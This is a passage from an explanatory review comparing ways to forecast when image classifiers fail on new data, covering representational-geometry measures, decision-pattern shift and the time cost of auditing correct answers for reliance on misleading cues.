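Another competing method uses the geometry of a model's internal representations, so it needs neither altered questions nor a reading of the model's work. Inside an image classifier, each picture becomes a point in a space with many dimensions, and the pictures of one class form a cloud. In *Diagnosing Generalization Failures from Representational Geometry Markers* (March 2026), Chou, Kirsanov and colleagues measured the shape of these clouds using only familiar images. Two measures predicted failure well. Effective dimension is roughly the number of directions of spread that matter for telling classes apart, and utility falls when the network compresses the clouds too much. Low values may mean that the network relies on a small set of specialised features.

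They applied this to 20 well-known network designs, each with an older and a newer set of trained weights. The newer weights were always more accurate on the original task. To see which weights would do better on new images, they trained a simple classifier on top of each network for each of nine new image collections. The published table gives a prediction for 14 of the designs, and these predictions were right in 92 of 126 comparisons (73%).

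Chou and colleagues report that choosing by ordinary accuracy was right in only 37% of comparisons, a figure that seems to cover all 20 designs. Calculated from the published scores, the figure for the same 126 comparisons is about 32%, so the measures' advantage over accuracy is real. But the measures favoured the older weights for 13 of the 14 designs, and always choosing the older weights would have been right in 85 cases (67%). Most of the measures' success may therefore come from one difference between the two generations of weights.

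The results also depend on the kind of change. These tests used new classes of object, which meant training a new classifier. When the researchers kept the same classes and corrupted the images, for example by adding noise, ordinary accuracy was the best predictor. Neither test identifies a cue or shows that a particular right answer rests on the wrong evidence.

*Understanding Generalization through Decision Pattern Shift* (Deng, Li and colleagues, 2026) compares the internal features behind a new prediction with the average pattern for its class in training. The difference usually correlates above 0.8 with the loss of accuracy on new data. But the method needs new images with known labels, and a developer who has those can measure the loss of accuracy directly. This makes the method more useful for diagnosing a failure than for forecasting one.

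### What an audit adds, and its cost

No study covered here tests whether an audit improves a forecast that already uses both ordinary accuracy and variant tests. Grounding predicted performance far better than accuracy did on Reich and Schultz's edited images, which they had designed to expose bad grounding, but only about as well as accuracy did in Rahman and colleagues' video study. Zhang and colleagues compare their detector only with other detectors, and they label their data with a variant test, removing the hint. Their detector can save the work of running that test for a known kind of hint, but it can't show that an audit provides information the test doesn't.

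A fair test of whether the audit improves forecasts would need many models and a later change that nobody had used to design the variants. Before the change, researchers would record each model's ordinary accuracy, its accuracy on variants and its share of flawed successes. They would forecast each model's loss of accuracy from the first two measures, then add the third and check whether the forecasts improved for models left out of the fitting. Eight or ten models would not be enough, because the measures tend to rise and fall together.

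The improvement may not be large. If the company with the tin app has already thought of new packaging, it can recolour the tins and test the app without inspecting any answers. An audit is most valuable when it finds a cue that nobody had thought of, but explanation methods have done worst at finding such cues. An audit could still help when a realistic variant is hard to make, or when a developer with a limited budget has to choose which variants to write.

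An audit mostly takes people's time. Suppose an expert needs ten minutes to check one right answer and never misses a flaw. If 10% of answers are flawed, reading at random takes 100 minutes for each flaw found. Reading only the answers the monitor flags takes about 31 minutes per flaw at a 10% false-alarm rate and about 60 minutes at a 24.3% rate. However, it misses 56 of every 100 flawed answers. For each cue found this way, someone must then make altered inputs for the retest and check them as carefully as in a variant test.
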